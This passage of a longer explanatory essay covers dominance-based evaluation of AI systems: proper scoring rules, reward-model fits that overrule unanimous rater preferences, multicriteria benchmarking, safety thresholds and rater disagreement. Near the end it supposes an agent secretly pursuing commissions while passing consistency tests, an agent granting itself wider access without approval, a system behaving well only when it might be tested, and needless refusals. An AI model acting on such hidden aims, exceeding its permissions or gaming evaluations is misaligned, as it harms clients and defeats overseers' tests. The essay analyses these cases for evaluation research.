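*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) describes a theorem of this kind by Predd and colleagues. If a set of forecasts breaks the laws of probability, some other set that obeys them scores better whatever happens. The theorem covers any finite set of possibilities and any continuous, strictly proper rule that adds up separate scores for each event.

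The theorem doesn't guarantee that the same correction improves the forecasts under every rule. Suppose an evaluator gives errors on the first question three times as much weight. If the bill passes, the original forecasts score 0.84 and a pair of 50% forecasts scores 1, which is worse. Changing the forecasts to 55% and 45% instead lowers the weighted score from 0.84 to 0.81 if the bill passes and from 1.24 to 1.21 if it fails. So evaluators who weight the questions differently can agree that the model's answers are wrong and still disagree about how to correct them.

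## Reward models that overrule unanimous preferences

Developers often train a language model using a *reward model*, a second model that scores responses. They fit the reward model to raters' comparisons of pairs of responses to the same prompt, then adjust the language model to produce responses with higher scores. If every rater prefers response A to response B, a reward model that scores B higher is wrong by every rater's standard. Yet the usual way of fitting reward models can produce this error even when the developers know every rater's complete ranking.

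### Fitting scores to comparisons

The usual method assumes the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that a rater prefers response y to response z depends on the difference between their scores:

P(y preferred to z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores imply a probability of one half, and a lead of ln 2, or about 0.69, implies two thirds. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that minimise the total loss

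Σ ln(1 + e^(−[r(preferred) − r(rejected)])), summing over all comparisons.

A comparison adds ln 2 to the loss if the two responses have equal scores, almost nothing if the preferred response scores far higher, and increasingly more as its score falls below the other's. Each comparison therefore pushes the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down. When all the raters prefer the same response in a pair, all their comparisons of that pair push the scores in the same direction, so one would expect the preferred response to end up with the higher score.

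They do if every response can have its own score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set the derivative of the loss to zero and find that, for each response y,

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average share of raters who prefer y to z.

Both averages are over all responses z, counting y as tied with itself. The result assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often. The right-hand side is the Borda score, which comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule. The left-hand side increases with r(y), so responses with higher Borda scores get higher fitted scores.

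Suppose every rater prefers A to B and has transitive preferences. Any rater who prefers B to a third response then also prefers A to it. A therefore does at least as well as B against every other response and wins every comparison with B, so its Borda score and fitted score are both higher than B's.

This guarantee doesn't extend to disputed pairs. Suppose three raters rank three responses X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X. Everyone prefers Y to Z, and the fit scores Y higher. X wins an average of 60% of comparisons against the other two responses and Y wins 70%, so Y gets the highest score, although most raters prefer X to Y. If the developers leave out Z, X scores higher than Y. Whether Y should score higher than X depends on how to combine conflicting preferences, and the raters' agreement about Y and Z doesn't determine that.

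### Why a shared set of weights can fail

A reward model also has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it can't store a separate score for each one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) explains a popular design in which a language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features, and a small final layer turns the features into a score. In the simplest version, the features are fixed and the score is their weighted sum, so fitting the model means choosing the weights.

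In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that in this simple version the best-fitting weights can score B above A even though every rater prefers A. The result covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide class of other convex losses. Ge and colleagues assume that each rater's own ranking follows from some set of weights on the same features. Any one rater's weights would therefore respect every unanimous preference, so the model can get these pairs right.

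Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the error with the idea of a budget, meaning a limit on the weights. Suppose there is a single rater, and some weights put every pair in that rater's order. Multiplying these weights by a large number brings the loss close to zero, while a pair in the wrong order always has a loss of at least ln 2. So with no limit on the weights, the best fit puts every pair in the rater's order.

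Now suppose the squares of the two weights must add up to 1. The rater gives helpfulness a weight of 0.5 and harmlessness a weight of 1:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Rater's score | Best-fitting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The rater prefers R to Q, but the fit ranks Q above R. P differs greatly from the other two responses, mostly in helpfulness, so the fit puts nearly all the weight the limit allows on helpfulness, about 0.998, compared with 0.055 on the other attribute. The rater's own weights, scaled down to meet the limit, would rank all three pairs correctly but have a total loss of 1.68, compared with 1.34 for the best fit.

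When there are several raters, their disagreement can limit the gaps between rewards even if no one imposes a limit. If two of three raters prefer C to B, the loss on that pair is lowest when C's reward is 0.69 higher than B's. A larger gap increases the loss from the third rater's comparison by more than it reduces the loss from the other two.

### Four responses and three raters

This example adapts a proof by Hollender and Kraiczy, with rounder numbers. Two raters care only about helpfulness, and one cares only about harmlessness.

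| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Best-fitting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.003 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | −4 | 0.55 |
| D | 4 | −6 | 0.86 |

The first two raters rank the responses D, C, A, B, and the third ranks them A, B, C, D. The only pair they agree on is A and B, where all three prefer A. But the best-fitting weights are both negative, about −0.07 for helpfulness and −0.19 for harmlessness, so A scores lower than B because it is better on both.

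Treating A and B as tied for now shows where the negative weights come from. The raters split two to one on each disputed pair, so the ideal lead in each would be 0.69. But if C led B by 0.69 and D led C by 0.69, D would lead B by twice that. The best compromise puts C 0.52 above B and D another 0.36 above C, so the second step is about two thirds of the first.

The features make that ratio hard to reach. From B to C, helpfulness rises by 3 and harmlessness falls by 4. From C to D, helpfulness rises by 1 and harmlessness falls by 2. If the model rewards only helpfulness, the second step is a third of the first. If it penalises only harmlessness, the second step is half of the first. To raise the ratio above a half while keeping both steps positive, the model has to penalise both features. This puts B above A, because A leads slightly on each feature, but the two are so close that changing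 the weights hardly affects the loss from comparing them. If A's lead on each feature were more than about 0.022, the best fit would put A above B.

The raters don't have to settle their dispute to see that this fit is faulty. Weights of 0.2 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness would produce the order D, C, A, B. That order agrees with the fitted one on every disputed pair and corrects the pair on which everyone agrees, so each rater would find it closer to their own ranking. It would raise the total loss by less than 0.1%. (This assumes that the raters' preferences are the right standard, and people can agree for bad reasons, as the two duellists did.)

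The gap of 0.003 between A and B is trivial, but the model applies the same weights to new responses. Every rater would rank a response with 5 for both helpfulness and harmlessness first, but the model would give it −1.3, the lowest score of all.

### More flexible models and better data

A more flexible reward model can still have this problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it persists for polynomial scores of any fixed degree. Their construction needs 4 responses for degree 1, 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10, always with two features and three raters. A polynomial of high enough degree could avoid the error on those responses by giving each one the score it would get without the restriction, but it would still make the error on some larger set of responses.

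They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more units, given a suitable finite limit on parameter size. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, as long as the architecture is fixed.

These theorems show that errors are possible, but not that they are common. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers often train the features along with the final layer, and describe the linear model as a convenient special case. They also don't expect perfect unanimity in practice. Unanimity is more plausible if the "raters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, each of which judges every pair.

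Dong and colleagues show that richer features help a model distinguish responses but can also reveal majority preferences that run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no single score can fit. In tests on synthetic data and three real datasets, the fit was often best with an intermediate number of features. The tests measured how well the model fit all the raters' preferences together, not how often it overruled unanimous ones.

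Changing the data can solve the problem for linear rewards. Each comparison corresponds to an arrow from one response's features to the other's. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if the arrows cover all directions uniformly and have equal length, the best fit respects every unanimous preference, including those about pairs it has never seen. (At least two raters must have different priorities, or there may be no best fit.)

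With such data, for fitted weights of a given size, each rater's loss depends only on the angle between those weights and the rater's own, and it shrinks as the angle shrinks. If the fit had ranked B above A when every rater preferred A, turning the weights towards the direction from B to A could reduce their angle to every rater's weights at once. That would lower every rater's loss, so the original fit couldn't have been the best.

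The four-response example is far from this ideal. The arrows for the disputed pairs all point towards roughly the same mix of more helpfulness and less harmlessness. They are between 2.2 and 7.2 units long, while the arrow between A and B is 0.014. Developers can rescale the arrows to equal length, but covering all directions may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Both conditions matter, because Hollender and Kraiczy also construct a case in which the directions are uniform but the lengths vary, and the error still occurs.

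### Enforcing unanimity directly

Another approach is to make unanimity a constraint. Ge and colleagues propose a rule that fills a ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that some set of weights could put there without overruling a unanimous preference, and chooses the one that beats the most others by majority vote. The rule depends on which majorities are unanimous. Ge and colleagues prove that any linear method that uses only which response each majority prefers must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference. This matters in practice because Halpern and colleagues report that many developers reduce raters' answers to a majority vote before fitting a reward model.

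The rule from Ge and colleagues also needs at least one set of weights that respects every unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) drops that requirement by adding an adjustment, called slack, to each response's weighted sum. A linear programme then finds the smallest total slack that puts every unanimous pair in the right order by at least a margin η. It applies the same condition to majority preferences, leaving some out where they form a cycle. The weights must lie between −1 and 1, since otherwise the programme could meet any margin by making them larger. The paper also notes a correctable error in Ge and colleagues' proof.

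In the four-response example with η = 0.01, weights of 1 and 0 satisfy every constraint without slack. For m responses, the total slack needed is at most η⌊m²/4⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, because the programme can always set the weights to zero and space the adjustments η apart. For four responses, the adjustments would be 1.5η, 0.5η, −0.5η and −1.5η, and their absolute values add up to 4η. Some sets of responses and rankings require a total slack of at least half this bound.

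Slack is no help with new responses, because only the weights apply to them. A second version of the programme therefore also charges the weighted sum λ times the amount by which it misses each required margin. Its total slack is at most the smaller of

η⌊m²/4⌋ + ληN and (η + Δ√d)⌊m²/4⌋,

where N is the number of constrained pairs, d is the number of features and Δ is the greatest distance between the features of two responses in a constrained pair. Raising λ can therefore increase the slack only up to a limit.

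Nasipuri and colleagues tested this version on the Habermas Machine deliberation dataset, in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a question. They used 500 questions and 768 features, and counted how often the weighted sum, without slack, reversed a constrained pair:

| Pairs reversed | Ordinary Bradley–Terry fit | Linear programme |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
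| Other majority preferences | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| Total | 17.51% | 1.39% |

The paper's headline reduction of 16.12% is the difference in percentage points between the two totals. Most of it comes from pairs on which the raters disagreed, and the ordinary fit already got almost 98% of the unanimous pairs right. The percentages were also measured on the pairs that the programme used as constraints, so they don't show how well it would do on new responses. The ordinary fit may also have been at a disadvantage, because Nasipuri and colleagues kept its weights between −1 and 1, which is itself a kind of budget, and stopped the fitting after at most 100 steps.

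With only 500 features, the programme still had fewer reversals in total than the ordinary fit (13.31% against 20.50%), but it reversed more of the unanimous pairs (5.07% against 3.34%). One likely reason is that the programme treats a majority of three to two like a unanimous vote, while in the Bradley–Terry loss the two dissenting votes largely cancel the other three. Someone looking only for errors that every rater would recognise should therefore prefer the ordinary fit in this case. The programme's lower total is an advantage only if overruling three raters out of five also counts as an error, and the other two might not agree that it does.

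## Comparing whole systems on several criteria

People who choose between AI systems usually have scores for many prompts on several criteria. Averaging the scores requires a weight for each criterion, and people dispute the weights. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) defines a benchmark that lets users choose any weighting from a permitted family. But a weighted average can't combine accuracy with grades such as "curt" and "polite" unless someone decides how far apart the grades are.

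Comparing systems by majority vote across criteria avoids weights and units, but may not produce a ranking. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to published results for older language models on 57 subjects. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Such circles appeared in 51 of the subjects. Ranking models by their average position prevents circles, but in 44 subjects, adding one more model reversed the order of two others.

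Voting works when the criteria's rankings fit certain patterns. Gordienko and colleagues found one such pattern across all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and criteria they checked. When the rankings fit no such pattern, evaluators may need a method that can leave some systems unranked.

### Generalised stochastic dominance

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a method for classifiers, programs that sort data into categories. The evaluators record which scores are *ordinal*, meaning only their order matters, and which are *cardinal*, meaning the differences between them matter too. They then consider every utility function consistent with that information. One system dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high under all these functions.

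Suppose two customer-service assistants each answer three prompts. Accuracy out of 100 is cardinal and tone is ordinal.

| Prompt | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90, polite | 60, curt |
| 2 | 55, curt | 70, polite |
| 3 | 80, polite | 80, polite |

B gives the better answer to prompt 2, so neither assistant is at least as good as the other on every prompt. First-order dominance doesn't rank them either, because someone might care only whether accuracy reaches 60, and B's always does while A's sometimes doesn't.

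Treating accuracy as cardinal excludes that person. A compatible utility function must give a higher number to an answer that is better on one criterion and no worse on the other. It must also respect the sizes of improvements. One improvement counts for at least as much as another if it adds at least as much accuracy and its change in tone covers the other's. Going from B's answer to A's on prompt 1 adds 30 points and turns curt into polite. Going from A's answer to B's on prompt 2 adds only 15 points for the same change in tone. So every compatible function satisfies

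u(90, polite) − u(60, curt) > u(70, polite) − u(55, curt).

Rearranging this shows that A has the higher total utility on the first two prompts. The assistants tie on the third, so A strictly dominates B.

With more prompts, a computer can check for dominance by finding the smallest expected advantage of one system over the other,

D(A, B) = the lowest value of E[u(A)] − E[u(B)] over all compatible u.

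A dominates B if D(A, B) is at least 0. If the best answer in the table scores 1 and the worst scores 0, D(A, B) is 0, because each assistant gives two polite answers and A's lead therefore almost vanishes for someone who cares almost entirely about tone. D(B, A) is about −0.22, which is the value for someone who scores curt answers near 0 and polite answers with accuracies of 70, 80 and 90 at about 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

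If A's first answer had been curt, there would be no verdict, because someone who cared mostly about tone would prefer B. There would also be no verdict if the evaluators included the person who uses a pass mark of 60. A company that has to correct every answer scoring below 60 by hand may have good reason to use such a pass mark, so calling accuracy cardinal involves a value judgement as well as a fact about measurement.

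*Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) defines the *GSD-front* as the set of systems that no rival strictly dominates. The paper describes these systems as potentially optimal, but the definition doesn't guarantee that, because it compares each system with only one rival at a time. It can therefore keep an option that no single rival beats but a mixture of rivals does, like the city hotel that scored 4 for both Ana and Ben. Similarly, a company might do better by sending each prompt to one of two rivals at random than by using a system on the front.

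### Testing whether a rival dominates

Results on three prompts don't establish how the assistants would do on others. To account for chance in the choice of prompts, Jansen and colleagues test the hypothesis that a rival dominates the system. They calculate D(rival, system), which is far below 0 if the rival does much worse under some compatible function. They pool the two sets of scores, split the pool at random into two groups many times, and recalculate D for each split. The p-value is the share of splits with a D at least as low as the original D. To conclude that a system is on the front, they must reject dominance by every rival, so the overall p-value is the largest of the individual ones.

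This assumes that the data sets or prompts are independent draws from the population of interest. Suppose that up to k of the s draws are *contaminated*, meaning that they could have come from anywhere. The robust version of the test counts a random split as evidence against dominance only if its D exceeds the real one by more than

2k/(s − k).

With 7 contaminated data sets out of 80, the margin is 14/73, or about 0.19.

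Jansen and colleagues tried this on seven standard classifiers and 80 data sets from OpenML, a platform where users share results. They treated accuracy as cardinal, and training and testing times as ordinal because times depend on the computer. The tests showed that the support vector machine was not dominated by four of its six rivals, and this conclusion would hold even if 7 of the data sets were contaminated. The simplest comparison, which rules out a classifier if a rival is at least as good on every criterion and every data set, eliminated none of the seven.

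In the sample itself, simple decision trees dominated four methods, including the usually stronger XGBoost. Dominance has to hold even for someone who cares almost entirely about accuracy, so the trees must have been at least as accurate on average. Jansen and colleagues checked the records and confirmed the pattern, but they warn that users upload results with varying settings, which makes the platform's data less representative.

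### Human text against five decoding strategies

A language model produces probabilities for the next piece of text, and a *decoding strategy* turns these into text. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, tested whether any of five strategies dominated human writing. For 50 openings from Wikipedia and news articles, they compared the human continuation with five by Qwen 2.5 7B, one for each strategy. Two of the researchers each scored all 300 texts from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. The third score, Q*Text, combines automatic measures of fluency, coherence and diversity, and was the only one they treated as cardinal.

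| Source | Mean Q*Text | Mean rating, first rater | Mean rating, second rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 47.95 | 3.08 | 3.44 |
| Temperature sampling | 38.66 | 2.24 | 2.60 |
| Top-k sampling | 35.06 | 2.46 | 2.62 |
| Top-p sampling | 32.33 | 2.70 | 2.68 |
| Contrastive search | 23.60 | 2.18 | 2.42 |
| Beam search | 7.02 | 1.64 | 2.36 |

All five p-values were below 0.05, so Garces Arias and colleagues concluded that human text is on the GSD-front. This conclusion is modest, because the table shows that human text had the highest average Q*Text, so no strategy could have dominated it in this sample. The test shows that luck is an unlikely explanation for this, but it doesn't establish that human text dominates any of the strategies. The conclusion is also fragile, since it would hold only if no more than one of the 50 prompts were contaminated.

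Q*Text also reintroduces disputed weights. Garces Arias and colleagues explain that it is a weighted average, with penalties for extreme values, and that its nine parameters were tuned to match earlier human ratings. Treating differences in Q*Text as meaningful means accepting those parameters. The two raters didn't agree closely. Their weighted kappa was 0.324, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

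### Allowing small violations

Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, test for almost dominance on several criteria. They use the fact that one system first-order dominates another exactly when we can pair their results so that, in every pair, the first system's result is at least as good on every criterion. *Optimal transport* is the mathematics of finding the best pairing.

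For the two assistants, the best pairing matches A's 90 with B's 80, A's 80 with B's 70, and A's 55 with B's 60, and the tones match in each pair. Only the last pair violates dominance, by 5 points. With squared differences, the *violation ratio* is

5²/(10² + 10² + 5²) = 25/225,

or about 0.11. A ratio of 0 means dominance and a ratio of 1 means dominance in the other direction.

Rioux and colleagues conclude that one system almost dominates another only if the ratio is below a tolerance by more than sampling error could explain. The ratio is never negative, so the tolerance must be above 0 for that conclusion to be possible. As with Leshno and Levy's ε, someone has to decide how large a violation is acceptable.

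Estimating the best pairing is also hard with many criteria. The error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d) for n prompts and d criteria, so with nine criteria, halving the error could take 2⁹ = 512 times as many prompts. Rioux and colleagues avoid this by slightly blurring the pairing, so that four times as many prompts are enough to halve the error.

They ranked 12 early instruction-following models on nine automatic measures, using between 100 and 5,000 prompts. Their ranking was closer to one based on ChatGPT's judgements than the rankings from two methods that first merged the nine measures into one. This suggests that merging lost useful information, though agreeing with ChatGPT is a weak test of quality. To get a complete ranking, they averaged each model's violation ratios against all the others and counted its wins. The order of two models can therefore depend on which other models are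 included, as in the rankings that Gordienko and colleagues criticised.

### Dominance as a safety constraint

Average scores can hide rare disasters. Suppose one model's answers always have a harm score of 1, while another's score 0 in 99% of cases and 100 in the rest. Both average 1. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) addressed this by linking second-order dominance to average results in the worst cases.

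*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies dominance to training. An earlier method made a model more helpful while limiting its average harm, as scored by a second model. The new method instead compares the trained model's harm scores with the original model's at every percentile. In the paper's experiments, this made answers less harmful than the earlier method did, while keeping them about as helpful.

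However, their constraint doesn't guarantee dominance. It adds up the improvements at percentiles where the new model is less harmful, subtracts nothing where it is more harmful, and requires the total to reach a minimum. If the original model's harm score is always 1, the model with the rare disasters has a total improvement of 0.99, even though its worst 1% of answers are a hundred times as harmful as before.

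Chittepu and colleagues also allow different weights for different percentiles. With all the weight on the worst 1%, the same model would show no improvement. But choosing the weights means deciding how much a rare severe harm matters compared with many mild ones, and a dominance test was supposed to avoid that decision.

### What a sample can't establish

Dominance has to hold across the whole distribution, including outcomes that evaluators rarely see. If a system causes a disaster once in 10,000 prompts, a test with 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing it. With 50 prompts, the number used in the decoding study, seeing no disasters is still compatible with a disaster rate of almost 6% at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, evaluators need about 30,000 prompts without a disaster. Even if both systems passed that test, evaluators would know only that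 disasters are rare in both, not which system has fewer.

Some safety checks make this worse by switching off the randomness in a model's answers and looking at one answer per prompt. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that such checks systematically underestimate risk. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request 95% of the time and comply 5% of the time. The check would show only the refusal, but someone who asked 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

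A test that fails to reject a hypothesis doesn't confirm it. The support vector machine's tests against decision trees and logistic regression weren't significant at the strict level that Jansen and colleagues used for multiple tests. Those two methods may dominate it, or 80 data sets may be too few to show that they don't. Two systems also aren't necessarily equal when neither dominates the other, since each may be much better for some users.

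### Thresholds on the worst results

Evaluators who must choose a system can set a threshold instead. In *StepCOPS*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) certify a floor that at least 90% of a system's scores should reach. They tested 24 configurations of six small open-weight models on 11 benchmarks, using 4,000 prompts to propose a floor for each configuration and 2,500 new ones to check it. If 10% of a configuration's scores were really below its floor, about 250 of the new scores should fall below it. The first configuration to pass can have at most about 207 below its floor, a strict limit that accounts for testing 24 configurations at once. The method then selects the configuration with the highest certified floor, or none if every certified floor is too low.

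The configuration with the best average score, 82.4, ranked 18th by tenth-percentile score, at 49.6. StepCOPS usually selected a configuration with an average of 78.6 and a tenth percentile of 65.1. Neither configuration first-order dominates the other, so dominance alone couldn't have determined which to choose. Someone who can easily discard bad answers might reasonably prefer the one with the higher average.

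The 10% threshold also doesn't account for how bad the scores below the floor are. A model whose worst 9% of answers are slightly disappointing can get the same floor as one whose worst 9% are catastrophic. Choosing the 95% confidence level means weighing a false certificate against having no certified system to use, and choosing the lowest acceptable floor means deciding what is good enough.

Safety, toxicity, truthfulness, factuality and appropriate refusals each make up 20% of the benchmark's prompts, so half of a model's answers in one domain could fall below the floor without pushing the overall share above 10%. Shihab and colleagues therefore also report each domain separately, and found that their method improved the tenth percentile in all five. A stricter evaluator could require a certified floor in every domain, so that factual accuracy could not make up for too many unsafe answers.

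The scores come from three AI judges. Shihab and colleagues take the median score and subtract a fifth of the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so an answer that divides the judges loses points even if the median judge is right. The certificate covers only these scores, so a system with a high certified floor can still give harmful answers that the judges accept. When Shihab and colleagues compared the scores with the benchmarks' own failure labels, they found a false-pass rate of 5.3%.

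## What dominance leaves undecided in alignment evaluation

Suppose a booking agent's real aim is to earn as much commission as possible from train companies. It can pursue that aim as consistently as an honest agent pursues its client's interests. The same is true of worse aims, which leads to a general argument about the limits of tests that don't assume agreed values:

1. A capable system with a harmful aim can choose consistently.
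2. A consistency test passes any record that some possible aim explains. If the harmful aim counts as possible, the system passes.
3. The evaluators can therefore condemn the system's choices only by their own standards.
4. Without agreeing on a single standard, they can condemn a choice only if all their standards rank some alternative higher, given what they know about the consequences.

So dominance can fail to identify a harmful choice as an error whenever the evaluators' standards conflict or the consequences are too uncertain. The first premise is only that an AI can consistently pursue a harmful aim, not that this is common.

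### Excluding harmful aims

Evaluators can reply that they are free to exclude plainly harmful aims. If no admissible utility function gives any weight to commissions, paying £140 for a £90 ticket is an error, however much commission it earns. This reply works well for gross harms, since an agent that poisons a water supply fails by any standard most people would accept.

Excluding an aim doesn't exclude every choice the aim recommends. Suppose the evaluators admit any value of an hour from £5 to £60, and the client's actual value, which nobody has asked about, is £20. The agent keeps paying £115 extra for a train that saves two hours, because the faster company pays commission. Each booking costs the client £75 more than the time is worth to them. A hundred such bookings leave the client £7,500 worse off, yet none of them is dominated, because all of them would suit a client who values an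 hour at £60.

A less careful agent would be easier to catch. If it also refused to pay £12 to save two hours, because the company running the faster train paid no commission, its bookings would imply that an hour is worth at least £57.50 and at most £6. Seeking commission would explain this record, but no standard the evaluators accept would. Checking whether any acceptable standard fits the whole record can therefore expose a harmful aim that sometimes favours the faster train and sometimes the slower one, but not an aim that always favours the faster train.

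Uncertain consequences are a separate problem. Suppose an agent repairing software can wait for an engineer's approval or give itself wider access. Wider access saves £100 of the engineer's time but might cause a leak costing £1 million, so it's worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below 1 in 10,000. If the evidence allows any chance from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000, evaluators can't tell which choice is better, even though everyone agrees that leaks are bad. Evaluators also have no bad choices to judge if a system behaves well whenever it might be under test.

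### Which questions dominance can settle

| Evaluation question | What the evaluators must agree on | Can dominance settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the order of the options change the choice? | An option's position has no value and isn't evidence of quality | Usually |
| Does the system cause harm that benefits nobody? | The harm counts against the action | Usually |
| Does it refuse requests when refusing protects nobody? | The facts about who could be harmed | Usually |
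| How much risk is acceptable for more helpful answers? | How much help makes up for a given harm | Only if the verdict is the same for every admissible trade-off |
| Do the company's interests count, or only the user's? | Whose utility functions to admit | No |
| Should the system take a gamble or a certain benefit? | An attitude to risk | Only if one option stochastically dominates |

An assistant's refusal to explain how to kill a frozen computer program is easy to judge. It inconveniences the user and protects nobody, so it is worse than answering by any standard that values the user's time.

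Many refusals are harder to judge. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. One of the most divisive was a question about which objects the academic literature most often records in self-harm incidents. A nurse might need the answer, but it might also help someone hurt themselves. If evaluators agreed that it could never help anyone hurt themselves, refusing would be a dominated choice. If they think it might do so once in 100,000 requests, they have to decide how many nurses' questions they would need to answer to justify that risk. Better evidence would narrow the dispute, but would settle it only if the risk was negligible or so large that every admissible trade-off favoured refusal.

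A case can also be borderline because one person's preferences change. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Refusing is best by her earlier preferences and ordering the food is best by her later ones, so no policy is best by both, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories. Some of the assistant's choices can still be errors. If it orders the food, it shouldn't pay £12 for a meal that the same restaurant sells for £9, since Alice didn't want to waste money at either time.

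### How often people agree

Dominance can settle fewer comparisons as more people's standards count, because all of them must agree. Suppose each rater independently prefers response A to response B with probability 0.8. Two raters agree 68% of the time, three agree 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³), and ten agree about 11% of the time.

Real raters sometimes agree more than this. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), people compared pairs of responses by AI agents that had access to private information, and two raters agreed on the better response 78.1% of the time. When three raters split, at least two of the three pairs of raters disagree, so three raters can split on at most 1.5 × 21.9%, or about 33%, of comparisons. All three would agree on at least 67%.

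How often ten raters are unanimous depends on how their disagreement is distributed across questions. Suppose there are two possible answers and pairs of raters agree 78% of the time. If every question is equally divisive, ten raters are unanimous about 26% of the time. If everyone agrees on 56% of the questions and splits evenly on the rest, they are unanimous about 56% of the time.

*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) provides an example of each pattern, though its 880 raters were language models, which judged from interviews whether people showed signs of depression. Among the 540 raters that were reasonably good at ranking patients, pairs disagreed on 40% of patients, and groups of ten were split on 94%. If all patients had been equally divisive, groups of ten would have been split on 96%. Among the 75 raters that met stricter accuracy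 requirements, pairs disagreed on 12% of patients. If all patients had been equally divisive, all 75 would then have agreed on less than 1% of them, but they agreed on 47%. After this selection for accuracy, most of the remaining disagreement was concentrated in particular cases.

These figures suggest that dominance could settle half to two-thirds of comparisons for a panel of three. For a panel of ten, the share could be anywhere from about 5% to more than half.

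Unanimity is harder to reach with larger and more varied panels. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 104 Americans judge 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". An expert's label differed from the majority's in 34% of the conversations, usually because the expert called a conversation unsafe and the majority didn't. The expert and all the raters could therefore have agreed on at most 66% of the conversations, and with 104 raters the real figure is probably far lower.

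Careless answers can also prevent unanimity. Each of these raters answered 16 safety questions per conversation, and one "yes" was enough to make their overall rating "unsafe". If raters mistakenly answer one question in a thousand wrong, all 104 will rate a harmless conversation "safe" about 19% of the time.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who talked to 21 models about subjects they chose. People rated replies to their own prompts, so the ratings don't show how often everyone agrees on a shared set of questions. But in the American sample, even the most popular model would be a person's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others. Preferences also differed among people who had typed almost the same prompt, such as one asking whether God exists.

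Some of this disagreement is noise. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) points out that when three raters split two to one over whether a post is hateful, the dissenter may have a different standard or have misread the post. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined how much each person's ratings in the *PluriHarms* data varied within a theme. Most people were more consistent than chance, though how consistent varied widely, and there was no separate group of careless raters to remove. Asking experts may not help either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) attributes experts' disagreements to their different professional frameworks and norms.

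Other features of these datasets make disagreement look more common than it would be in ordinary use. Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts, with 64% of their target sample in the middle three of eleven levels of harm. And raters who disagree about whether a reply is "unsafe" may still agree that another reply is safer, which is all that dominance requires.

Agreement can also be misleading, because it depends on which options people see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that four responses sampled from one model included one reflecting traditional values only 15% of the time on average. When the researchers asked for four responses representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot about a bereavement and all four replies are secular. Religious and secular raters may agree on the best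 of the four, although many of the religious raters would have preferred a reply that mentioned faith.

Developers who train only on cases without disagreement may lose much of the improvement that training could bring. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), training that required full consensus lowered a toxicity score by 0.039, compared with 0.158 for majority vote and 0.242 for keeping every rating. Part of the gap may reflect how few examples a consensus rule leaves.

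### Inconsistent and systematic failures

A system with a harmful aim is a greater problem for these tests if it pursues that aim consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistently models fail by running the same tasks many times and using the formula

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average result and the target, and variance measures how widely the results scatter around their average. Suppose an agent's code passes a test in 90% of runs. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the mean squared error is 0.1, of which 0.01 is squared bias and 0.09, or 90%, is variance due to inconsistency.

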